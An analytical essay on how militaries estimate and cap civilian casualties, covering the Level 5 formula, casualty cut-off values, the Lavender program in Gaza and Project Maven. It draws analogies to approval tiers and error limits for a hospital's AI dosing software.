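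A rough calculation suggests how much the caution reduces the risk. In the earlier example, fragments were dangerous out to 60 metres, and total error added 10. Most bombs land within 10 metres of the aimpoint or miss in some other direction, so a person at the 70-metre line is usually about 70 metres from the explosion. If the risk falls with the square of the distance, as it would for fragments spreading out evenly, that person's risk of a serious wound is about 7 percent. With 20 people at that distance, the chance of at least one serious wound is 78 percent, down from 88 percent at 60 metres. Getting it below 10 percent would require each person's risk to be about half a percent. Rounding up and worst-case guidance are unlikely to reduce the risk that far on their own, though a case that passes at Level 1 with a small bomb may well have enough margin.

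### The distances that protect friendly troops

Armies also calculate how close their shells may fall to their own soldiers. US Army doctrine lists "risk estimate distances" for mortars and artillery at 10 percent and 0.1 percent probabilities of incapacitation. If 20 soldiers are at the 0.1 percent distance and their outcomes are again independent, the chance that at least one is incapacitated is about 2 percent.

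The injury criteria differ too much to conclude that the military protects its soldiers a hundred times better than it protects civilians.

| | Civilian limit, Levels 1 to 3 | Stricter troop distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Less than 10 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Injury | A serious wound | Physically unable to take part in an assault within five minutes of the attack |
| Posture | Standing | Prone |
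| Clothing | Summer-weight uniform, unprotected | Winter clothing and a helmet |

A soldier can have a serious wound and still be able to fight for five minutes, and a prone soldier in a helmet is harder to wound. A civilian standing at the 0.1 percent distance would therefore have more than a 0.1 percent risk of a serious wound. The real gap between the two standards is probably well under a hundredfold, but nobody can calculate it without the wound data. Commanders may also accept the 10 percent distance for their own troops, who know the shells are coming and can lie down, when they badly need fire close by.

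Bagshaw suggests that these distances could be applied, by analogy, to protecting civilians. If risk falls with the square of the distance, reducing it from 10 percent to 0.1 percent means multiplying the distance by ten, so 60 metres becomes 600. The true figure would be lower because fragments slow down in the air, but even so, few strikes in a town would pass the first three levels. The others could still go ahead in some cases, but more of them would need Level 4 analysis or a casualty estimate at Level 5, where someone would at least have to count the people in the market.

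### Screening AI decisions in the same order

The order of the tests is the part of this procedure most worth borrowing. Analysts start with a quick test that has a large margin, and examine a case in detail only if it fails. The hospital program that recommends drug doses could work the same way. Its first check would pass any dose that is safe even for the frailest adult on the ward. Software would then check the remaining doses against the patient's weight and kidney function, and a pharmacist would review any that still looked dangerous.

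Suppose 900 of 1,000 prescriptions pass the first check and another 80 pass the second. The pharmacist reviews the remaining 20, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes each. Reviewing all 1,000 would take more than 83 hours. The time saving is safe only if the first check errs heavily towards false alarms, because nobody looks again at the 900 that pass. The first check also catches only overdoses, so doses that are too small would need a separate check.

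A dose that fails the first check should pass a later one only if somebody has changed the dose or learned more about the patient. Most of the progress from Level 1 to Level 3 works this way, because planners reduce the danger by committing to a particular weapon or fuse. Part of the move to Level 4 instead changes the measure from wounds to structural damage. An AI developer whose system fails a test for dangerous doses could similarly switch to a measure that the system passes, such as agreement with the textbook, but would first need evidence that the new measure predicts harm to patients.

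The result also has to be reported with its conditions. A low estimate for a bomb with a delay fuse does not apply to the same bomb without one. Similarly, a test of the dosing program with the kidney check on is no evidence that the program is safe with the check off.

The military also restricted estimates made in a hurry. When a target might disappear, aircrew or observers on the ground could make a quick "field" estimate, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff typically did not authorise them to use Level 4, so they had to rely on the larger radii. A hospital could likewise let a hurried night doctor accept any dose that passes the first check, but require a pharmacist to review any dose that needs closer analysis.

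A limit on the risk to each person is not enough by itself. If the program sets the dose for a batch of 20 infusion bags, a mistake reaches 20 patients, but a check based only on the risk to each patient would give the same result for the batch as for a single prescription. The first check should therefore limit the expected number of people harmed by each decision as well as the risk to any one of them.

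## Estimating casualties and setting a cut-off

At Level 5, analysts estimated how many people a strike would kill or injure, then compared the estimate with a number in the rules of engagement to see who had to approve the strike.

### The Level 5 formula

In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told analysts to calculate casualties separately for each building or open space within the weapon's effects:

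Casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

Population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet, so the first two terms give the number of people in the affected area. The casualty factor is the share of them who become casualties. The formula does not separate deaths from injuries.

| Input | Where it came from | How uncertain it is |
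|---|---|---|
| Total floor area | Length × width × number of floors | Slightly, if the images are clear |
| Fraction affected | The share of the building inside the radius, to the nearest 5 percent | Moderately |
| Population density | A regional table, by type of building and time of day | Very, especially in wartime |
| Casualty factor | A choice between 1.0 and 0.25 | Very, because there are only two values |

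The density tables covered more than two dozen kinds of place, from village houses to stadiums, with separate figures for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. They used "standard maximum" densities, which should make the estimate too high on an ordinary day. But the tables could be badly out of date. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures. An article in Just Security criticises a newer model that used mobile phones to estimate where people were in Gaza, because power and network cuts were frequent and young children and elderly people may not carry phones.

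The definition of "day" could also be misleading. If analysts could not judge local routines, they counted the day as starting at morning nautical twilight, often close to an hour before sunrise. The estimate would then use the daytime density while most families were still in bed.

The casualty factor was 1.0 for anyone outdoors. For buildings, analysts divided the radius into an inner and an outer ring. They used 1.0 if any part of the building was in the inner ring and 0.25 if only the outer ring reached it. Moving the aimpoint by a metre could therefore cut the estimate by three quarters. For a target with both civilian and military uses, the factor was always 1.0. The Joint Chiefs' instructions give no reason for setting the lower value at 0.25.

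Analysts added up the results for all the buildings, included any human shields and any casualties that specialist agencies predicted from floods or chemical releases, then rounded up to a whole number. The Joint Chiefs insisted that nobody present the total as a precise "casualty count".

### An apartment block by night and by day

Suppose an apartment block near the target has 20,000 square feet of floor space. A quarter of it lies within the radius, so the affected area is 5,000 square feet. All of that area is in the outer ring, so the casualty factor is 0.25. The table gives 6 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 2 by day.

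- At night, 5 × 6 × 0.25 = 7.5, which rounds up to 8 casualties.
- By day, 5 × 2 × 0.25 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3 casualties.

If the cut-off is 5, the analyst adds the restriction "Day attack only" and records the strike as "low". A "low" result at Level 5 can therefore mean that the analyst expects three casualties.

Now suppose that families who have fled fighting elsewhere move into the block and triple the number of occupants.

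| Situation | Night estimate | Day estimate | Result with a cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densities from the table | 8 | 3 | Low, day attack only |
| Three times as many people, day and night | 23 | 8 | High |
| Three times as many at night, and nobody leaves by day | 23 | 23 | High |
| Densities from the table, but one corner is in the inner ring | 30 | 10 | High |

The third row may be the most realistic, since displaced families often have no job or school to go to. If so, an analyst who relied on the table would report 3 casualties for a daytime strike when the formula should have given 23, and restricting strikes to daytime would protect nobody.

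Errors in the inputs multiply. If the density and the casualty factor could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true number behind the night estimate of 8 could be anywhere from 2 to about 30. The 2015 method let analysts replace the table's density with a better figure from a commander on the ground, but that figure remained valid only while someone kept watching the target and the routines of the people around it.

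Overcrowding contributed to one of the worst strikes of the campaign against the Islamic State. On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in west Mosul. According to Defense Daily, the bomb set off explosives the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for the previous two days, and the general who approved the strike did not know that the civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A casualty cut-off could not have sent this decision to a higher authority, because it applies only to civilians included in the casualty estimate.

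### A rule about who may approve

The rules of engagement for each operation included a casualty cut-off value (NCV). If the estimate was at or below the cut-off for at least one period of the day, the strike was classed as low and the commander could approve it for that period. If every estimate was above the cut-off, the strike was classed as high and the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it.

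The cut-off determined which strikes needed higher approval, not which were lawful. *'Excessive' ambiguity* (Wright, 2012), a study of proportionality by a US military lawyer who had served in Iraq, cites experts convened by Harvard University. They concluded that such a rule neither replaces the proportionality assessment nor makes an attack lawful. With a cut-off of 5, a strike expected to injure three people could still be unlawful if the target were a single empty truck, and a strike expected to injure ten could be lawful if it stopped an attack on a town.

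Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a research paper for the think tank Chatham House, notes that armed forces often adopt policies stricter than the law. A low cut-off is therefore not evidence of a strict legal standard. A force may set its cut-off at zero to keep public support, even if its lawyers do not believe that one civilian death is always excessive.

### From 30 to zero, and out of doctrine

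The number came from an argument between commanders and a lawyer. Peter Gersten, who ran a drone operations cell at the start of the war in Afghanistan, told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar on 7 October 2001, the first night of the war. A lawyer at US Central Command in Florida refused to allow a strike because the four people with Omar might be civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away.

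A few months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on civilian casualty limits in advance. According to Gersten, this was meant to let the commander on the spot decide without further argument. If the limit had been 6 that night, the commander could have counted all four men as civilians and still gone ahead, so it would not have mattered whether they were bodyguards.

| Operation | Reported limit |
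|---|---|
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Afghanistan, 2009 | 1 |
| Afghanistan, from August 2010 | Commanders had to determine that no civilians were present |
| NATO's campaign in Libya | 0 |
| Campaign against the Islamic State, until late 2016 | 0 for most targets |

The figures for Iraq and the Islamic State come from Defense Daily, and Gillard describes the 2010 directive and the Libyan limit. These limits are hard to compare because they also depended on the target. Gersten said that a strike on Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30, while the value for a low-level commander was typically zero. Anonymous Israeli sources have described even higher values for senior targets in Gaza.

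Gersten later became a deputy commander in the campaign against the Islamic State and recalled asking for permission to go as high as 14 or 15. His immediate superior eventually told him to call Central Command directly. He sometimes woke its commander, General Lloyd Austin, in the middle of the night, and said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100".

Gersten may have called Austin only when the case was strong, which would mean the cut-off had already screened out weaker cases. Or Austin may have trusted him so much that the call was a formality. One officer's memory is not enough to tell which is right, and a count of refusals across the whole campaign would be much better evidence. But a general woken at night to make an urgent decision is poorly placed to question an estimate.

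The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily in 2021 that the military had not found cut-offs "either effective or useful", and the Pentagon listed the change among the lessons of the campaign against the Islamic State. Garlasco said that a wider practice called civilian harm mitigation had replaced the cut-off. It covers training, planning, tracking casualties, investigating them and compensating victims. These activities are useful, but none determines whose approval a particular strike needs.

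In mid-2021 it was still unclear whether the Pentagon would bring back the cut-off or adopt a non-numerical substitute. There is little public evidence about later practice because rules of engagement are normally classified. Removing the term from the shared method would not by itself stop a commander from putting a number in the rules for a particular operation.

### Is a number better than none?

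Sarah Holewinski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that the cut-off was a "forcing mechanism". She argued that without it, nothing makes commanders discuss before a campaign begins how many civilian casualties they would accept. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, thought the cut-off was especially important in air campaigns, where the people ordering strikes never meet the people living below.

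Woods also said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs lead to better outcomes for civilians. This is plausible, but cause and effect are hard to separate. Governments tend to set low limits when the fighting is less intense and they have time to wait, and civilian deaths would probably be lower in those periods anyway. For instance, the limits for strikes against the Islamic State loosened at the end of 2016, during the battle for Mosul, a densely populated city.

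A written number also makes decisions easier to review. An investigator can check whether the estimate was above 5 and who signed. If the rule only requires commanders to use good judgement, the investigator has to reconstruct what the commander was thinking.

Critics object to the cut-off for different reasons. Gersten objected to lawyers trying to "quantify the morality" of decisions that commanders may have to make in seconds. David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air war against Iraq, objected to setting it at zero. He argued that this went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war against the Islamic State, giving the group more time to commit atrocities. His argument supports raising the cut-off rather than removing it. To make the case, he would also need to estimate how many lives faster bombing would have saved, which he did not do.

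Garlasco's complaint is more damaging because it applies wherever the cut-off is set. He said the Pentagon never checked its predictions against actual deaths, and asked what use the cut-off was if nobody could trust the estimate. With a cut-off of 5, the difference between estimates of 5 and 6 looks decisive, but in the apartment block an estimate of 8 could have meant 2 deaths or 30.

This is a good reason not to treat the number as a final judgment, but a rough estimate can still be good enough for deciding who should review a strike. A hospital that sends every patient with a high temperature to a doctor doesn't need a thermometer accurate to a hundredth of a degree. The cut-off fails in this role only if the estimates barely distinguish dangerous strikes from safe ones or are consistently too low. Out-of-date population densities could easily cause such underestimates.

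Commanders can also treat the cut-off as permission to strike. Gersten imagined a commander reasoning, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in." A commander who thinks this way has skipped the proportionality assessment, and may stop looking for a smaller bomb or a better time once the estimate is low enough. Analysts under pressure also have a reason to choose inputs that lower the estimate. In the apartment example, changing the fraction affected from 25 to 15 percent would reduce the night estimate from 8 to 5 and move the strike into the low category.

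A limit on each strike also does not cap the total. A commander who approves 200 strikes, each estimated to cause 3 casualties, has accepted a total estimate of 600 without referring any of the strikes to a higher authority.

### How far experts disagree about proportionality

Without a fixed number, the decision depends on a commander's sense of what is excessive. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether experts agree on what is excessive. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the researchers surveyed 289 academics in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much harm to civilians would be legitimate.

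The researchers judged the answers by whether experts agreed with each other, whether their answers responded to the factors that should matter, and whether they resisted bias. The academics and officers, unlike the public, did well at responding to the right factors. But neither group of experts came reasonably close to agreement.

Experts can understand a principle well and still disagree widely about how to apply it. Suppose one expert would accept 2 civilian deaths to destroy an ordinary target and 4 to destroy one twice as valuable, while another would accept 20 and 40. Both adjust correctly for the target's value, but their limits differ by a factor of ten. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said the missing piece was a coefficient that converts military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties. He said the researchers had hoped that experts would supply it,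 "but they couldn't".

Among both academics and officers, Americans answered the survey differently from non-Americans, and Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Respondents were judging hypothetical attacks, so their answers are weak evidence of how either army behaves in war.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article about the experiment, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching the problem through virtue ethics, by considering what a person of good character would do. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute argues that if nobody can agree on the right number, the law should focus on how the military reaches its decision and how it investigates harm afterwards.

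The disagreement strengthens the case for a cut-off. If two commanders with the same estimate would make opposite decisions, the safety of a family in the apartment block depends on which of them is on duty. A shared cut-off at least sends both cases to the same smaller group of people, who can compare cases. This does not make the number correct, because whoever chooses it has no agreed coefficient either.

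### What "expected" harm means

The proportionality rule applies to the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause. Suppose a strike has a 90 percent chance of harming nobody and a 10 percent chance of killing 40 people in a shelter next door. The most likely outcome is zero deaths, the average is 4, and the worst case is 40. With a cut-off of 5 deaths, the strike would need higher approval only if the planners used the worst case.

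The Harvard experts whom Wright cites read "expected" as "more likely than not", which excludes the 40 deaths because they have only a 10 percent chance of happening. Gillard disagrees, arguing that the word implies no particular degree of certainty. In her view, planners must consider any harm that a reasonable person in their position would have foreseen, and its likelihood affects only how much weight they give it.

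Gillard's reading is better because the alternative gives strange results over many strikes. In 100 strikes like this one, about 10 would hit the shelter and kill 400 people in total. If "expected" meant more likely than not, planners would count none of those deaths in any of the 100 decisions, even though they could predict the total quite accurately.

If weight is proportional to likelihood, Gillard's approach counts a one-in-ten chance of 40 deaths as 40 × 0.1 = 4, the average. But she does not prescribe that formula, and it might be reasonable to give that chance more weight than four certain deaths. Neither author supports using the worst imaginable case, which would rule out nearly every attack near a town.

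The Level 5 formula comes closest to estimating the average number of casualties, with a safety margin because it uses high population densities. But it gives only one number, so an estimate of 4 could mean four near-certain casualties or a small chance of many more.

Reporting a range would help, but somebody still has to decide which end to use. Wright imagines 35 enemy soldiers, four light armoured vehicles and a tank blocking a bridge beside a three-storey apartment building. Between 36 and 72 civilians may be inside, and an air strike would probably kill or seriously wound four to nine of them. He proposes rating the civilian harm and the military advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, and then comparing the two ratings.

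| Military advantage | Marginal harm | Moderate harm | Substantial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Proportionate | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Excessive |
| Substantial | Clearly proportionate | Proportionate | Uncertain |

Wright suggests one possible scale, in which up to one casualty could be marginal, two to four moderate, and five or more substantial. The estimate for the bridge spans two of these categories, so if the advantage is moderate, the attack is proportionate at four casualties and excessive at nine. Wright's table makes the reasoning easier to follow, but he still relies on the commander's good faith and common sense to choose the rating. His top category is also very broad, since it includes both five casualties and 500.

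The bottom-right cell is uncertain because the authorities disagree. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I says that incidental losses should never be extensive, whatever the military advantage. The Harvard experts think that a valuable enough target can justify extensive harm. Wright would resolve the doubt in favour of protecting civilians.

The legal assessment also covers more harm than the formula does. If bombing a power station stops a water treatment plant and people fall ill, Gillard would count the illness as long as each step was foreseeable. The Level 5 calculation had no step for such illness, because it counted mainly people within reach of the weapon's effects. A strike could therefore be under the cut-off even if the legally relevant harm was much larger than the estimate.

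### Tying AI approvals to estimated harm

An organisation that uses AI could copy the most useful part of the cut-off by requiring more senior approval as the estimated harm rises. Wright quotes similar US Army guidance, which recommends that only senior commanders approve operations with a very high risk of civilian casualties.

For the hospital program that recommends drug doses, the levels might look like this, with invented numbers.

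| Estimated dangerous overdoses per year | Patients that one mistake could harm | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Up to 5 | The chief pharmacist |
| More than 1 and up to 10 | 6 to 50 | The hospital's board |
| More than 10 and up to 50 | 51 to 500 | A national regulator |
| More than 50 | More than 500 | Nobody |

Each proposal goes to the higher of the two levels it reaches. Suppose the program just meets its limit of 10 dangerous overdoses per million prescriptions. On a ward that writes 50,000 prescriptions a year, it would cause an average of 0.5 overdoses a year, so the chief pharmacist can approve it. If the same ward uses the program for batches of 20 infusion bags, the board must decide, under the second column. Using it for 2 million prescriptions a year across the country would cause about 20 overdoses a year, so the regulator would have to approve it. The error rate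 is the same in all three cases, so a limit on the rate alone would not distinguish them.

The yearly total also prevents a hospital from avoiding board review by splitting a large project into small ones. If the chief pharmacist has already approved the program on two wards with 0.5 overdoses each, a third ward would bring the total to 1.5, and the board would have to decide.

When the estimate is uncertain, its upper end should determine who decides. If the tests cannot rule out 30 overdoses per million, the first ward could have 1.5 overdoses a year, so the board should decide on the proposal. This rule sends more cases to senior people, who will start approving them unread if they receive too many. Better testing narrows the range and returns some of those decisions to more junior staff, which gives the developer a reason to test more.

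The bottom row has no counterpart in the 2015 procedure, which let the President approve a strike at any casualty estimate, subject to the law. A hospital has less reason to allow approvals with no upper limit, because it rarely faces an emergency that only one piece of software can solve, and it can keep using its pharmacists while the developer improves the program.

Approvers should still need a reason to approve a program whose estimated harm is at or below the set level. The chief pharmacist should ask whether the program helps patients enough to justify even half an overdose a year, and whether an easy extra check would prevent it. Otherwise the level becomes permission to cause that much harm, as it did for Gersten's imagined commander. The hospital should also record how often each approver refuses proposals or demands changes. If a board has approved all 100 proposals it received,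 they may all have been good, but someone outside the hospital should read a sample to find out.

Each approval should lapse when the conditions behind the estimate change, just as a refined casualty estimate lapsed once nobody was watching the building. For example, if an adult ward starts admitting children, the old estimate no longer describes the ward's patients, so the chief pharmacist's approval should lapse.

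## Error rates accepted for AI-assisted targeting

The closest known precedent for an error limit on AI targeting software comes from the war in Gaza, where the Israeli military reportedly let officers act on a program's output after a check found it right nine times in ten. The military denies using the program this way. Outsiders assessing American targeting software have mostly had to compare civilian deaths before and after its introduction.

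### Lavender and the sample check

The Gaza account comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine and Local Call published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war described a program that used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, based on how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit describes a similar machine and gives examples of suspicious features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

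About two weeks after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand. According to Abraham's sources, the program had identified 90 percent of them correctly, and the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the person was a man.

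At its peak, the list contained 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior militants. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, the program had marked about 3,700 of them by mistake. The sources did not say how many of these people the air force attacked.

### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024, last updated October 2026), they describe Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence, and say that an analyst must examine each case independently, a second officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. The military repeated in September 2026 that trained people make these decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*.

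A larger New York Times investigation suggests how both accounts could be partly true. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials and on dozens of military records. At least eight officers said that some units checked targets more than others. Some officers confirmed a target only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, but three said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

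The evidence that some units skipped the check is therefore fairly good. The evidence for the 90 percent figure is weaker, because the figure comes from Abraham's anonymous sources and Kingsley's report contains no sample check or accuracy figure.

### What 90 percent leaves out

Even if the figure is right, it gives little information about the program's mistakes, and sample size is the least serious reason. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true rate was probably between 7 and 13 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 mistakes in a list of 37,000.

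Officers could also change the list after the check, which is a bigger problem. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets they attacked people with lower scores. If 5 percent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people are misidentified, and 10 percent of the full 37,000 are, then the remaining 17,000 include 2,700 of the 3,700 errors. Lowering the threshold would therefore add people from a group with an error rate of about 16 percent.

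The result also depended on what the staff counted as correct. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the staff used the same loose definition in the check, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

The mistakes also followed patterns. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes picked out police officers, relatives of militants, and people who happened to share a militant's name and nickname. According to B., most mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Checking that the target was male could not catch any of these mistakes.

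The choice of denominator can make the same program look much better or worse. The 3,700 errors are 10 percent of the list but only 0.16 percent of Gaza's population, so an official could truthfully say that the program wrongly marked fewer than two residents in a thousand. Neither figure includes the militants the program missed.

A hospital setting an error limit for its dosing program should likewise state which decisions it counts when calculating the error rate. It should also test borderline cases separately, and retest the program if anyone changes its alarm threshold.

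### Twenty civilians per strike

The Israeli military changed its limits on civilian harm within hours of the October attack. Kingsley reconstructs the sequence from military orders and interviews.

| Date | Limit on civilians put at risk |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 per strike, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
| 8 October 2023 | Also up to 500 per day across all strikes |
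| Two days later | No daily limit |
| 5 November 2023 | Special permission for more than 10, if the target is a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Special permission for more than 10 in nearly all strikes, except those on the most senior commanders |

Abraham's sources gave similar limits of 15 or 20 for junior militants, though B. remembered the limit dropping to five after the first week and then rising again. For senior commanders, both investigations report that the military sometimes approved strikes that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians.

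As with the American casualty cut-off, a strike within the limit could still be unlawful. The IDF say they weigh each strike individually, but Abraham's sources said nobody did so for strikes on junior militants.

The daily limit was a rare cap on total harm. At 20 civilians per strike, it allowed 25 strikes a day. Military officials called it a precaution, but Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, told the New York Times that officers might read it as a quota. Any published allowance carries that danger, but removing the cap left no limit on total harm.

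### How the errors compound

When the limit on civilian casualties is higher, each identification error can kill more civilians. If officers may attack a junior militant only when he is alone, attacking the wrong man kills one civilian. If the limit is 20 civilian deaths, the same mistake can kill 21 civilians, the misidentified man and 20 others.

The table applies the wrong-target part of the error budget to 1,000 strikes, 10 percent of which are aimed at the wrong person. Its death counts include the people targeted by mistake.

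| Other people killed per strike | Civilians killed in the 100 mistaken strikes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 600 |
| 20 | 2,100 |

If each strike also kills 20 other people, the army would have to cut its identification errors from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent to keep deaths from these mistakes at 100. Whoever raises the casualty limit should therefore also reconsider the error rate, because the accuracy tolerated under the old limit would be too low under the new one.

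A correctly identified target may also have left before the strike. One of Abraham's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved with his family by the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were inside.

Suppose that 90 percent of identifications are correct and that one target in five has left before the strike, whether or not the identification was correct. Only 72 percent of strikes (0.9 × 0.8) then kill a militant. If each strike kills five bystanders, about seven civilians die per militant killed, although planners expected five. If each house actually holds 15 bystanders, about 21 civilians die per militant killed, even though no single strike exceeds the limit of 20.

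+972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* compared the total death toll in Gaza with a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 militants as killed by May 2025. The 83% figure doesn't measure how often Lavender was wrong, because it covers every kind of attack and includes bystanders. The civilian share would be lower if the database missed many dead militants, and higher if many civilians were still uncounted under rubble.

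### Estimating occupancy from phones

The number of bystanders was itself a rough estimate. According to Kingsley, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks across, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. If half the usual activity remained in a sector, officers typically assumed that half the residents of every building there remained, so a house that normally held 10 people would count as holding 5.

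This method is weak because people who stay behind in a war tend to gather together. Suppose ten houses had 10 residents each, half of the residents leave, and the remaining 50 move into two of the houses. The model's estimate is five people in each house. The total is right, but eight houses are empty and the other two hold 25 people each.

A model can be accurate on average for a whole neighbourhood and still be badly wrong about the houses that officers choose to attack. For example, a model might estimate five people per house for ten houses, of which eight are empty and two hold 25 people each. If officers bombed these houses at random, they would kill five people per strike on average. But in strikes on militants at home, officers waited until the target appeared to be in the house, so each strike would hit a house with 25 people although the model estimated five.

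On 16 November 2023, Israel bombed the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen people had lived there before the war, so if 80 percent of the neighbourhood had left, the model's estimate would have been about three occupants. Two surviving brothers told the New York Times that 52 people were inside and at least 42 died. Phone reception had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so a search for the residents' phones might have suggested that the house was empty.

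Officers sometimes used better methods, such as hacking a target's phone to hear who was near him or tracing the phones of the building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. They often lacked time to do this for low-ranking militants. From November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance.

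### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme that developed AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage, and later the Maven Smart System. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by the Intercept and Airwars, examined American strikes in Somalia before and after the technology arrived. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), dates the technology's arrival to December 2017, citing the journalist Katrina Manson. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the changes are calculated from those counts.

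| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

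The rise in the share of harmful strikes, from one in seven (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), could be due to chance. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, a gap this large would appear roughly one time in four.

The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement that commanders there have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one, even without AI.

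A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes, so it cannot show whether Maven increased or reduced harm. If the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes to one in four, Maven may have prevented some harm. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that drawing significant conclusions is nearly impossible. Its statement that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm is better supported.

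The counts are also uncertain. The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had found between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* raises the concern that Airwars may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, though this criticism is about the data for 2023, several years after the period in the table.

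A better study would compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules, in the same months and against similar targets. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and may not always know. According to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify the targets of American strikes in Iraq in February 2024. The Defense Department later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command later said that it "did not know" whether AI had been used. Without records of which strikes used AI, even the military cannot work out its effect.

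### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer called Barakat was travelling home from an olive press with two friends. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that he was a civilian victim and has never released the results of a second review.

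If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was deciding that the people in it were a threat. A test of how well Maven detects vehicles would count Barisha as a success, and making the software more sensitive would produce more such cases. Any error limit therefore has to cover the decision to attack as well as the detection that prompted it.

### The case that AI protects civilians

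The Israeli military said in a Washington Post report, carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, argued that finding enemy capabilities faster shortens the war and so reduces casualties. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

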